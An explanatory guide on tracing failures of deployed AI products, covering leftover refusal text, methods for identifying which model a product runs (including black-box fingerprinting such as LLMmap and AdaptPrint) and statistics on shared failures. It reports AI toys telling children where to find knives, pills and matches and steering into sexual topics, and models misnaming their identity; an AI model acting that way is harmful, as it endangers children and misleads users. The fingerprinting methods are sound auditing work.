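An attentive reader could have caught all of these cases, which would have occurred even if the model had perfect judgement about what to refuse. The publisher later retracted the paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces*. Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* attributes the retraction to suspected undeclared use of AI and duplicated text and images.

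Several of the Amazon sellers' titles run two clauses together in the same odd way, as in "this request it goes against" and "this task it requires". Chatbots don't normally write like that, so the same listing software may have altered all of these titles. Or one business may have been trading under several names. ChannelX expects sellers whose accounts Amazon closes to open new ones. Neither ChannelX nor Tangermann identifies any shared software or owner, so the number of independent deployers is unknown.

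Testing for the cause by replacing the model could give a misleading result. If fox8's operator had switched to a model that never refuses, the refusal posts that exposed the botnet would have disappeared, so by this test ChatGPT caused them. But the new model would have written the hateful posts the operator wanted, and the botnet would have been harder to find. Before running the test, the investigator has to decide whether the failure is the visible refusal or the publication of text that nobody checked.

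### Refusals that software can recognise

There is a good argument that the provider's API design was also partly at fault, even though the model gave a perfectly good answer. When a web page doesn't exist, the server sends the code 404, so the program that requested the page can detect the error. A refusal arrives as ordinary text where the product name should be. The seller's script can't distinguish it from a product name, so it publishes the apology.

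Providers have since added signals that let software detect a refusal. In August 2024, seven months after the Amazon listings, OpenAI introduced a separate refusal field for answers that must follow a fixed data format. A developer's software can check this field before using the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's API began returning "refusal" as a reason an answer ended.

These signals don't cover every case. Anthropic's applied only when a separate safety filter had stopped the answer, so a refusal written by the model itself came back as ordinary text. A request for missing product details isn't a refusal on policy grounds, so it may not trigger a signal. And an author who copies text from ChatGPT's web page never sees what the API returns.

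An investigator with access to a seller's script can test how much the missing error signal mattered by running the same refusals through the script with and without the signal and counting how many become product names. If the script already discards responses marked as errors, the signal will stop all the refusals, which means it would have prevented the bad titles. If the script ignores such marks, the signal will make no difference until someone rewrites the script to check for it.

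## Finding out which model a product runs

A leftover refusal is at best a clue to which model wrote a text, and the reporter with three wrong cancellation answers needs stronger evidence. The reporter knows only that the furniture retailer, the phone company and the gym chain all pay for access to the same model, but the gym might use that model to summarise emails and run its customer assistant on a cheaper one.

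The reporter has to find out which snapshot of which model produced a particular answer on a particular day. The best evidence is in the provider's and deployer's logs. Contracts and supplier lists are the next best, followed by public claims and then fingerprinting (identifying a model from its answers to chosen questions). The product's own statement about its model is the weakest evidence.

### Logs, contracts and public claims

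Logs can show which model produced a particular answer. The reporter can make the search easier by asking the assistant something odd, such as whether it's too late to cancel an order for eleven mauve footstools, and noting the time. The retailer can then search its logs for the question and see which model its software requested. If the software requested an alias, only the provider can tell which snapshot answered. If the retailer bought its assistant from a vendor, the retailer's logs may show only that the question went to the vendor, which then has to search its own logs.

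A provider that searches by customer name can miss the product, because the gym's assistant may reach the model through a vendor's account or a cloud company that resells access. Finding no such customer is therefore weak evidence that the assistant doesn't run the model. Searching the text for the mauve footstools is a much better test, if the provider has kept that text and is allowed to search it.

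Contracts and invoices show what a company bought and when, but outsiders rarely see them. Many companies do publish a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle personal data for them. The list shows who receives the data but often not why, and it rarely names a model. A company that downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) and runs it on its own servers has no model provider to list.

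Product pages, packaging and press releases are easier to find but less reliable, because a company has a commercial reason to name a famous model and may switch to another without updating them. A specific, dated claim that nobody disputes is still decent evidence. If the provider contradicts the claim, a good fingerprint may be better evidence than either company's statement.

### Fingerprinting step by step

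Security testers have long identified a remote computer's operating system by sending it probes and studying the replies. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) applies this method to language models inside other companies' products.

They begin by choosing questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from one model whatever the deployer has put around it. If d measures how far apart two answers are, a good question q makes the first of these averages large and the second small:

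- d(v(q), w(q)), over pairs of model versions v and w
- d(s(v(q)), t(v(q))), over pairs of configurations s and t around the same version v

A configuration here includes the system prompt, the settings that control randomness, and any retrieval. The question "What's the size of your training set?" is useful even though models often give a false answer, because the false answer tends to differ between versions and so helps identify the model. Some questions that distinguish models poorly on their own become useful in combination, because they separate models only in certain conditions, such as when the product uses retrieval.

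Next, the investigator asks the product the questions, typically three to eight, and records the answers. A separate machine-learning model then converts all the questions and answers into a single list of numbers, called a signature. This model is trained to place signatures from the same version close together and those from different versions far apart. Finally, the software compares the product's signature with those of known models and reports the nearest.

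LLMmap also has a simpler mode that picks one name from a fixed list. With as few as eight interactions, it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. It even distinguished two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they can process at once. But Pasquini and colleagues ran all their tests on applications they had set up themselves, so the 95% doesn't show how well the method works on commercial products with unfamiliar guardrails. They also ask anyone using LLMmap to get the product owner's permission first, which a journalist may not be able to do.

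Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) argue in *AdaptPrint* that fixed questions work badly on realistic products. Some of LLMmap's questions resemble attacks, so a guardrail may block them, leaving the investigator with the guardrail's reply instead of the model's. A long system prompt can also influence the answer more than the question does.

AdaptPrint uses a language model to write questions about the product's own subject. The questions need to get consistent answers from the same model but different answers from different models. Asking for a love poem wouldn't work, because the same model writes a different one each time. Asking who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics wouldn't work either, because nearly all models give the same name. A question for the gym's assistant might ask which of three memberships suits someone who travels a lot and has a bad knee. Models can answer this differently,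 but each has to weigh the same trade-offs every time.

The software then tests a pool of candidate models in three ways. It asks them the same question, has them continue the product's answer, and asks a follow-up question based on that answer. The best match is the candidate whose responses are most similar to the product's across all three tests. Li and colleagues checked the idea on four models by collecting 50 answers from each and measuring how probable every answer was under every model. Each model generally gave the highest probability to its own answers.

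In a test with 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases, in the top three in 90.3% and in the top five in 92.1%. The baseline method did so in about 48%, 69% and 77% of cases. LLMmap, an older method, reached 95%, but its test used different models and configurations, so its result isn't directly comparable with AdaptPrint's 80.6%.

### Unlisted, fine-tuned and routed models

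A method that must choose from a list of 42 models will misidentify any model not on the list. If 30% of products run unlisted models, a method that is 95% accurate on listed models will be right about 66.5% of all products. A list from 2024 also lacks every model released since, so an investigator has to rebuild it before using it.

It's safer to use a method that can reject every candidate on the list. LLMmap has a mode for adding new models to its database, and Li and colleagues report that AdaptPrint performs well when the right answer may be "none of these". *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents a method for identifying a product's retriever, the component that selects documents, rather than its language model. The method can report that the retriever is outside the candidate set or that confidence is too low to decide. In tests on 53 retrievers, where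 the simulated attacker had only 19 as candidates, it gave the right result in 92.5% of cases from the product's answers alone.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which can change its fingerprint. A fine-tuned model might still match its parent, or it might match another model or nothing on the list. How much accuracy fingerprinting loses depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model's answers. Even a correct match to the parent doesn't show whether the failure came from the parent or from the fine-tuning.

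Li and colleagues assume that the model stays the same during the test, but a router may send some questions to a different model. If it sends 30% of questions to a second model, the chance that all eight fingerprinting questions go to the first is only about 6% (0.7⁸), and a signature built from both models' answers may match neither model. The router may also send a simple question about cancellation to a small model and the harder fingerprinting questions to a large one. The investigator would then identify the large model correctly but wrongly attribute the small model's answer to it. Asking questions similar to the one that failed, and repeating them on several days, reduces this risk.

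### How much a match proves

The probability that a fingerprint match is correct depends on both the test's accuracy and how common the model is. Suppose a test detects model M in 95% of the products that run it, and wrongly reports M in 5% of those that don't. A match is then 95% likely to be correct if half the products tested run M, but only about 16% likely if 1% do.

| Products tested | Share that run M | Correct matches | False matches | Chance that a match is correct |
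|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% |

When few products run M, most matches to M are false, because they come from the many products that run other models. If a second test with different questions also matched a product to M, the probability that it runs M would rise from 28% to about 88%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. They may not be, since a guardrail that causes an error in the first test may well cause one in the second.

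The 5% false-positive rate may be too high for a method like LLMmap. If its errors were spread evenly over the 41 wrong names, it would wrongly report any particular model about 0.12% of the time, and a match to a model with a 2% share would be about 94% likely to be correct. But errors are probably concentrated among closely related models, which are also the hardest to separate in an investigation. The best way to find the rate is to run the test on products whose models are known from logs.

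Uncertainty also grows with the number of products matched. If five products are each matched to M, and each match has an 89% chance of being correct, the chance that all five run M is about 56%, assuming independent errors. Errors may not be independent if the products come from one vendor, since the same system prompt could make another model look like M in all of them. The matches would then tend to be right or wrong together, which raises the chance that all five are right but also means that a single mistake could make all five wrong.

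The failure under investigation shouldn't count as evidence of which model a product runs. A reporter who decides that an assistant runs M because it answers "14 days", and then concludes that M causes the 14-day answer, is arguing in a circle. A pattern of errors is otherwise a reasonable way to identify a model, and Garra and colleagues mention a method, ErrorTrace, that uses it to assign a model to its family.

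### Asking the product

Pasquini and colleagues don't consider it reliable to ask a chatbot which model it runs on, a method they call banner grabbing after a similar technique for identifying computer servers. They list 14 models that gave a wrong identity. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Qwen2-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, named Google's laboratory DeepMind. Eight of the 14 named OpenAI or one of its models at least some of the time, though OpenAI made none of the eight.

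Models can misidentify themselves because they can't inspect a label on their own weights. They base their answer on training text, any later training about their identity, and the system prompt. A model can pick up ChatGPT's name from web pages, which is also how Grok picked up OpenAI's refusals, according to xAI.

A deployer can also determine how an assistant identifies itself. It may tell the assistant to use a brand name, or leave an old model's name in the system prompt after switching to a new one. In WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*, a toy called Miko Mini described itself as "a friendly robot", which doesn't identify its model.

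These errors are particularly harmful in a search for shared failures because many of them name the same company. Five products on five different models could all claim to be ChatGPT, and a reporter who believed them would wrongly conclude that their failures had a common cause.

### The AI toys

A series of tests on children's toys shows how hard it can be to identify the model a product runs. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, published the first results in November 2025 in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group bought four toys with chatbots inside and asked them about dangerous household objects and adult topics, both at the start of a conversation and in sessions of up to an hour. One toy, Robot MINI, had "ChatGPT" in the title of its product page but couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test.

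The following month, PIRG tested another toy, a talking bunny made by Alilo. Landymore describes the results in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*. The Atlanta television station WSB-TV later asked the bunny its own questions.

| Toy | Evidence about its model | Questions about dangerous objects | Adult topics in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
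| Kumma, a bear by FoloToy | Product page names GPT-4o; users can select other models | Gave places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex explicitly and brought up new sexual topics |
| Grok, a rocket by Curio (unrelated to xAI's chatbot) | Privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity AI among the companies that may receive a child's data | Gave a place to find plastic bags; refused most other questions | Kept its limits, for example refusing to discuss weapons in a game about Norse warriors |
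| Miko 3, a robot by Miko | No model named on the product page or packaging | Gave places to find plastic bags and matches; refused most other questions | Kept no more than a few prompts in memory |
| Smart AI Bunny by Alilo | Box names GPT-4o mini | Refused to locate matches once, then did so when asked again | Discussed sex and brought up new sexual topics |

Curio's policy is stronger evidence that OpenAI receives data than that an OpenAI model writes the rocket's replies. The policy also mentions an outside service that turns the child's speech into text, and OpenAI sells that kind of service, so it may receive the data for that purpose. Miko's website described another of its toys, the Miko Mini, as "powered by GPT". Murray and colleagues point out that "GPT" can refer to a general technical design as well as to OpenAI's models, and Miko's engineers told WSB-TV that the Mini's model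 was designed from scratch. A Google case study seems to imply that Google's Gemini model helps provide the guardrails in Miko products, so one toy may depend on models from more than one source.

The evidence about Kumma is the clearest but easy to misread. One of the bear's most alarming answers, a step-by-step explanation of how to light a match, came while it was running Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, but the explicit sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) cites the match advice in explaining why OpenAI acted against FoloToy, without mentioning Mistral. Landymore writes that Kumma said it was running GPT-4o mini when PIRG tested it, whereas Murray and colleagues give GPT-4o. Investigators should therefore record the model for each answer rather than for each toy.

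### FoloToy's suspension and return

According to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*, OpenAI soon confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. The suspension is stronger evidence of FoloToy's use of OpenAI's services than the product page is, because OpenAI must have found an account to suspend. But it doesn't establish which model produced any particular answer.

FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN on 19 November that the company had taken the bear and its other AI products off its website. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) reported that the bear was back on sale by the end of the month, after what FoloToy called a "rigorous review". Futurism asked FoloToy and OpenAI whether OpenAI had restored access, but neither replied. Landymore nevertheless stated as fact in a December article that the bear was running OpenAI's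 latest GPT-5 models.

In March 2026, PIRG returned to the question in a report called *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.* Landymore writes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Both statements could be true if FoloToy had opened a new account under another name, or was buying access through a reseller whose account OpenAI had not connected with the toys. FoloToy might instead have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which need no account, in which case it named the right provider but the wrong model. The claim may also have been entirely false.

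PIRG's test of developer sign-ups made a new account seem quite plausible. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the companies' platforms, in under 15 minutes each. If signing up is this easy, a provider's customer list can't reliably show which toys use its models. OpenAI could have checked more thoroughly by searching all its customers' requests for the bear's system prompt, or for a question PIRG had just asked the bear.

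The sign-up test doesn't show that FoloToy opened another account. The number of toys on each model is uncertain too. In *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa writes that PIRG found over 20 toys powered by ChatGPT. Landymore is more careful about Google's model and says that at least five toys "claim" to use Gemini. If toymakers' own claims are the only evidence, these totals show how many toys are advertised as using each model, which may differ from how many use it.

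For its November 2026 report, PIRG tested seven chatbot toys, including Alilo's bunny, which it had also tested the year before. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the bunny and a panda made by GoLabs gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Earlier that month, Mortimer's *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (2026) described a bunny for toddlers that had given sexualised answers. An investigator should check who made that toy before adding it to a list of cases, because if it was Alilo, the product is already on the list.

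### What can be learned while the models are uncertain

The most useful comparison is between Kumma's two models, because the toy stayed the same. It gave dangerous information with both GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which is some evidence for a weakness in FoloToy's integration, or one that both models share, rather than a defect found only in GPT-4o. FoloToy had told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters, so a gap in that system could have let through answers from either model. But the questions were different. One set was about where to find objects, and the other was about how to light a match. The comparison also can't be extended to the sexual conversations unless someone repeats them with Mistral Large.

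Curio's rocket refused much more often than Kumma. If both toys ran GPT-4o, the difference would point to what Curio had built around the model, and GPT-4o alone would not explain Kumma's failure. If the rocket ran a different model, that model might explain the refusals. Either way, the rocket shows that a toymaker could sell a chatbot toy in 2025 that refused most of these questions.

Miko 3's good behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but Miko 3 normally treated each prompt as a new conversation, and even its chat mode retained only a few prompts. This would have limited any such decline whichever model Miko 3 ran.

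The resemblance between Kumma and Alilo's bunny is weaker evidence of a shared model than it looks. If both toymakers' claims are true, the toys run different models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The same testers also mentioned the children's programme *Peppa Pig* and asked about "kink" in their conversations with both toys, so some of the similarity in the answers must come from the similar questions.

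Kumma took about ten minutes to reach sexual topics, and the bunny took about twenty. That gap could come from the models, the guardrails or chance, since all the toys tested in November sometimes gave different answers to the same question. To tell these apart, PIRG would need to repeat each conversation many times and have logs that show which model answered.

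## Measuring whether failures coincide more often than chance

Products that make many mistakes will sometimes fail on the same question by chance, so a few matching wrong answers don't show that the products tend to fail together, even if the reporter knows from logs which model each one runs. To estimate how often matches would happen by chance, the reporter has to ask every product the same questions and record the right answers as well as the wrong ones.

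### The failure matrix

The results go into a failure matrix, a table with one row for each case and one column for each deployer. A cell contains 1 if that deployer's product failed on that case and 0 if it didn't. For four assistants, the first rows might look like this:

| Question | Furniture retailer | Phone company | Gym chain | Fourth company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I cancel an online order after three weeks? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
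| Who pays to return unwanted goods? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| How long is the legal guarantee? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can I pay in instalments? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of a column is that deployer's failure rate. A row of 1s, like the third, is a case on which every deployer failed. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* calls this a systemic failure and argues that it does more harm than other failures, because the person affected can't get a better result by switching to another company.

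The reporter's matching rule determines which answers are marked 1. If any wrong answer is marked 1, two assistants count as failing together even when one answers 14 days and the other answers 60. Under a stricter rule that marks only "14 days" as 1, a row of all 1s means that all the assistants made the same false claim.

A model's answers to the same question can also vary, so asking once can miss a weakness that all the products share. Suppose each of the four assistants gets a question wrong half the time. If the reporter asks each of them once, all four will fail only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If the reporter instead asks each one five times and enters a 1 if any answer is wrong, all four will get a 1 about 88% of the time. This rule also raises every deployer's failure rate, so the reporter has to apply it to every question on the list, not only the suspicious ones.

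### The homogenization ratio

*Picking on the Same Person* introduced the homogenization ratio, which compares how often all the deployers fail on the same case with how often they would do so if their failures were independent:

H = (share of cases on which all k deployers fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here k is the number of deployers and f₁ to fₖ are their failure rates. If failures are independent, the ratio is about 1. A higher ratio means that failures coincide more often than expected by chance, and a ratio of 0 means that all the deployers never failed on the same case.

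Suppose the four assistants answer the same 1,000 questions. The furniture retailer's and the phone company's each fail on 10%, the gym's on 20% and the fourth company's on 5%. If the failures are independent, all four should fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0001 of the questions, or 0.1 questions in 1,000. If the reporter finds 12 such questions, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 0.012 ÷ 0.0001 = 120.

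That figure is imprecise because it depends on only 12 questions. Even if the four failure rates are exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 60 to 210. With fewer shared failures, the ratio can be very misleading. A single question that all four assistants failed would give a ratio of 10, but there is a nearly 10% chance of at least one such question even if the assistants fail independently. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore also give the number of shared failures.

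For the same reason, the 1,000 questions shouldn't include any that the reporter chose because all four assistants were known to get them wrong. Just one of these would bring the ratio to 10. Rewordings of the same question can also inflate the count. If the 12 questions are all versions of "How long is the legal guarantee?", the reporter has found one shared failure and counted it 12 times.

*Picking on the Same Person* ran into the shortage of shared failures in an experiment with photographs of faces. The experiment began with four tasks, one of which was to detect glasses. The models rarely got the glasses wrong, and no face led to errors on all four tasks. The researchers dropped the two easiest tasks so that they would have some shared failures to measure.

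### The whole distribution of failures

The ratio uses only the rows in which every deployer failed. *Ecosystem-level Analysis* also compares the rows with no failures, one failure, two failures and so on. If deployers fail independently, each at its own rate, the number of failures in a row follows a Poisson-binomial distribution.

To find the expected share of questions with exactly one failure, the reporter adds up the four ways it can happen. The furniture retailer's assistant alone fails with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 6.84%, and the phone company's has the same figure. The gym's assistant alone fails with probability 15.39%, and the fourth company's with probability 3.24%. The total is about 32.3%, or 323 questions in 1,000. The other rows of this table come from the same method, and the observed counts are invented:

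| Assistants that fail | Questions expected under independence | Questions observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 616 | 694 |
| 1 | 323 | 210 |
| 2 | 57 | 60 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 12 |

Both columns contain 450 failures in total, so the assistants are as accurate as the independence calculation assumes. Their failures fall on fewer questions, which leaves more questions that all four get right. The row for three failures is especially useful because it has twice as many questions as the row for four, so chance affects it less, and because it includes failures like the 14-day answer that the fourth company's assistant avoids.

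Some cells of a real matrix will be empty because not every company receives every question. A gym, for example, is unlikely to be asked about sofa deliveries. *Picking on the Same Person* adjusts the ratio by multiplying, for each case, only the failure rates of the deployers that faced it, and averaging these products over all cases. The correction can be large. If half of the 1,000 questions went only to the furniture retailer and the phone company, the expected number of questions failed by every company that received them would be about five under independence, compared with 0.1 when all four receive every question.

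### High ratios without a known shared model

A ratio of 120 based on 12 separate questions is very strong evidence that the four assistants' failures are dependent. It doesn't show the cause, because a defect in the model, a shared help page or a set of hard questions could each make all four assistants fail on the same 12 questions.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis* shows how easily high ratios arise among products from competing companies. It uses an earlier audit of commercial systems that recognise spoken commands, classify facial expressions or judge whether a text is positive or negative. For each task, three companies' systems processed the same test sets, 11 in all. All three systems failed together more often than independence predicts on every one of the 11. The ratios below follow from the failure rates that the study reports for four of them:

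| Test set | Failure rates of the three systems | All three fail | Expected under independence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 |

The ratio of 260 came from three systems supplied by different companies, Google, Microsoft and IBM, so a ratio that high among products built on one model would not by itself show that the model was the cause. The researchers suspect that some of the systems shared training data or components, but the companies disclose too little for them to test this. They could also roughly reproduce the results by assuming that about a quarter of the cases are some 3.5 times as hard as average for every system.

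People's failures can also coincide. The same researchers compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, where a biopsy had established whether each lesion was malignant. The dermatologists' results coincided even more than the models' did.

The table also shows that a higher ratio doesn't always mean that failures overlap more. The ratio for spoken commands is about 50 times the ratio for spoken digits, yet in both tests all three systems shared somewhat more than half of the most accurate system's failures (53% and 59%). The spoken-command ratio is so high mainly because those systems seldom fail, which makes the expected rate tiny. In the reporter's example, all the companies shared 12 of the fourth company's 50 failures, or 24%. Publishing this percentage next to the ratio would help keep readers from taking a ratio of 120 to mean that nearly every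 failure is shared.

Another option is to subtract the expected rate instead of dividing by it, but this can change which products appear more dependent. If two assistants each fail on 10% of questions and fail together on 3%, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 2 percentage points. If two others each fail on 40% and fail together on 24%, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 8 points. *Ecosystem-level Analysis* found a similar conflict between the two measures in a set of photographs where ten people had labelled the emotion on each face. The difference grew as people disagreed more about a face, but the ratio was highest where they disagreed little.

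The ratio can rise even when an assistant improves. Suppose the fourth company fixes 12 of its assistant's 50 failures, all on questions that at least one other assistant answered correctly. Its failure rate drops to 3.8%, but the 12 shared failures remain, so the ratio rises from 120 to about 158.

Improvements of this kind seem to be common. The audit followed the same commercial systems from 2020 to 2022. When one of them improved, an average of only about 10% of its improvement came from cases that both of the others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the failures it could have fixed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system got 78 WAIMAI reviews right that all three systems had previously got wrong. It also began to fail on 78 others that both competitors got wrong, so the number of shared failures stayed the same.

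### Experiments that vary what systems share

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They show mathematically that this can make the group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker taken alone. *Picking on the Same Person* extends the term to systems that share only some components, such as training data or a foundation model, and tests whether more sharing leads to a higher homogenization ratio.

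The first set of experiments varied the training data. The researchers used records about people, including US census answers and German credit contracts, and trained a separate small model for each of two or three predictions about the same person. With the census data, one model predicted whether someone had a job and another whether they had health insurance. The models either all trained on the same sample of people or each trained on its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same population.

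Sharing the sample generally produced a higher ratio, across three datasets and four types of model. In some settings the ratios were equal or the separate samples had the higher one, even though the researchers averaged 25 trials for each setting. This is still fairly good evidence that shared training data can cause shared failures, because little else differed between the conditions. The models' individual failure rates were almost identical in both, so someone checking only accuracy would have missed the effect.

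The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. The same thing can happen with customer questions. Suppose two assistants each get half of the delivery questions and half of the cancellation questions wrong. A reporter who knows only these rates for each topic will calculate a ratio of 1. But if the results for each question show that both assistants failed on exactly the same ones, the ratio is 2. An audit that publishes only averages by topic can therefore hide a complete overlap in failures.

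The second set of experiments varied how much of a foundation model the systems shared, and its results were mixed. For images, the researchers built one classifier to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They tried three methods:

- **Training from scratch:** the classifiers use none of the foundation model's weights.
- **Probing:** the foundation model, here one called CLIP, keeps all its weights, and the researchers train only a simple classifier on its output.
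- **Fine-tuning:** training continues on the celebrity photographs and changes CLIP's weights.

Training from scratch gave the highest ratio, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. If sharing a foundation model causes shared failures, probing should have given the highest ratio and training from scratch the lowest. The researchers suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch had learned the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP's much broader training had protected the others from this. If so, learning only from the same celebrity photographs made failures coincide more than sharing a foundation model did.

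For text, the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and detecting hate speech. Probing again gave a higher ratio than fine-tuning. They also tried a lighter form of fine-tuning that leaves 99.92% of the original weights unchanged. It gave about the same ratio as full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, so the number of shared weights is a poor guide to how often failures will coincide.

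The text experiment had no condition without RoBERTa, so it can't show whether sharing the model raised the ratio. The four tasks also used different texts, so a failure matrix would have had no shared rows. The researchers had to compare groups of texts instead, based on whether they contained more female words, more male words or an equal number of each.

Deployers that call a model through an API usually don't change its weights, so probing is the closest of these methods to what the reporter's four companies do. But the classifiers in the experiments only chose labels and didn't write answers from a system prompt and retrieved documents. Different prompts and documents could make products built on the same model fail on quite different questions.

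Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, also study models fine-tuned from one foundation model. The three work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, which have an interest in whether many customers could suffer losses at once. They measure the correlation between two fine-tuned models' average errors, with each model tested on a different test set. They conclude that correlations between models are widespread, and that the combined risk is substantial when models share algorithms, training data or a foundation model.

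A correlation between average error rates is weak evidence that products fail on the same cases. Suppose two models fine-tuned from a poor foundation model each get 20% of cases wrong, and two from a good one each get 5% wrong. The averages are correlated, but the two models in each pair may fail on unrelated cases. Because the test sets differ, nobody can fill in a failure matrix to check. The researchers also used small samples and didn't try to make their models as accurate as possible, so finished products might show a different pattern.

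### Repeated rejection by one vendor's algorithms

Evidence from everyday use is hard to get because it requires records of what happened to the same person at several companies. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

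The employers shared a vendor, pymetrics, whose screening algorithms didn't involve a language model. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or didn't. Bommasani and colleagues didn't have the employers' final decisions. They count "not recommended" as a rejection because employers received about 2,400 applications for an average position and were unlikely to look at applicants the model hadn't recommended.

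In the resulting matrix, each row is an applicant, each column is a position, and a 1 is a rejection. Most cells are empty, since 84% of applicants applied only once. The observed rate is how often one person's applications to positions X, Y and Z are all rejected. For the baseline, the researchers calculated how often all three applications would be rejected if each came from a different, randomly chosen applicant.

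Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them. Only 522 people applied for ten, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected for all ten. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. A chi-squared test, which measures how far observed counts depart from expected ones, gave a statistic of 18,481, much too high for chance to be a plausible explanation. The statistic is a poor measure of the effect's size, because more than 500,000 people applied more than once, and even a modest excess would produce a high value in a sample this large.

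A simulation gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on the game results of 939 applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The researchers then simulated people applying for more positions, choosing ones that had shared applicants with the positions they actually applied for. A person would have to make 25 such applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

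The dependence could have several causes. Pymetrics used 42 of its models for more than one employer, and a model always gives the same game results the same score. This is the closest parallel to products that share a foundation model, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Most of the repeated rejections came from different models, though these still scored each applicant on the same game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days. Some applicants may also have been poorly suited to every position they applied for, and the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

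For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment fitted well with what would be expected if the companies had decided independently (chi-squared = 20.05, p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised screening.

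This comparison has two weaknesses. The economists designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no generally weak candidates whom every company would reject. Pymetrics assessed real people, whose appeal varies, and employers with unrelated screening systems might have rejected many of the same ones. The economists also rarely sent an identical CV to two companies, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat applications as coming from one person if they matched on name, race, gender and several other characteristics. A fairer test would compare how employers that use different vendors assess the same real applicants.

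## Checking whether other models fail in the same way

Hard questions can raise the homogenization ratio just as a defective model can, so the reporter has to test models from other providers on the same questions. If those models also produce the wrong answer that customers have 14 days to cancel, the error isn't specific to the model the assistants share.

The simplest method is to send the question many times on the same day to each model's API, including the suspected model's, without any company's prompt or documents. If the suspected model correctly answers 30 days, the false answer probably depends on something the companies added, and comparing the models without those additions can't explain it.

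### How difficulty alone makes failures coincide

Suppose 10% of the questions on a list are hard, and each product fails on half of them. The other 90% are easy, and each product fails on 1% of those. Within each group, two products fail independently. Each product's overall failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9%. Someone who knew only this rate would expect both to fail on 0.059 × 0.059 of the questions, about 0.35%. They actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01², about 2.5%, which is about 7 times as often.

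With four such products, the ratio is over 500. The ratio for the reporter's four assistants was 120, which hard questions alone could explain.

The excess disappears if the reporter looks at the hard questions separately. Each product fails on half of those, and both fail on a quarter, which is what we would expect if their failures were independent. In practice nobody knows in advance which questions are hard, but the reporter can get a good idea from how often rival models fail on each one.

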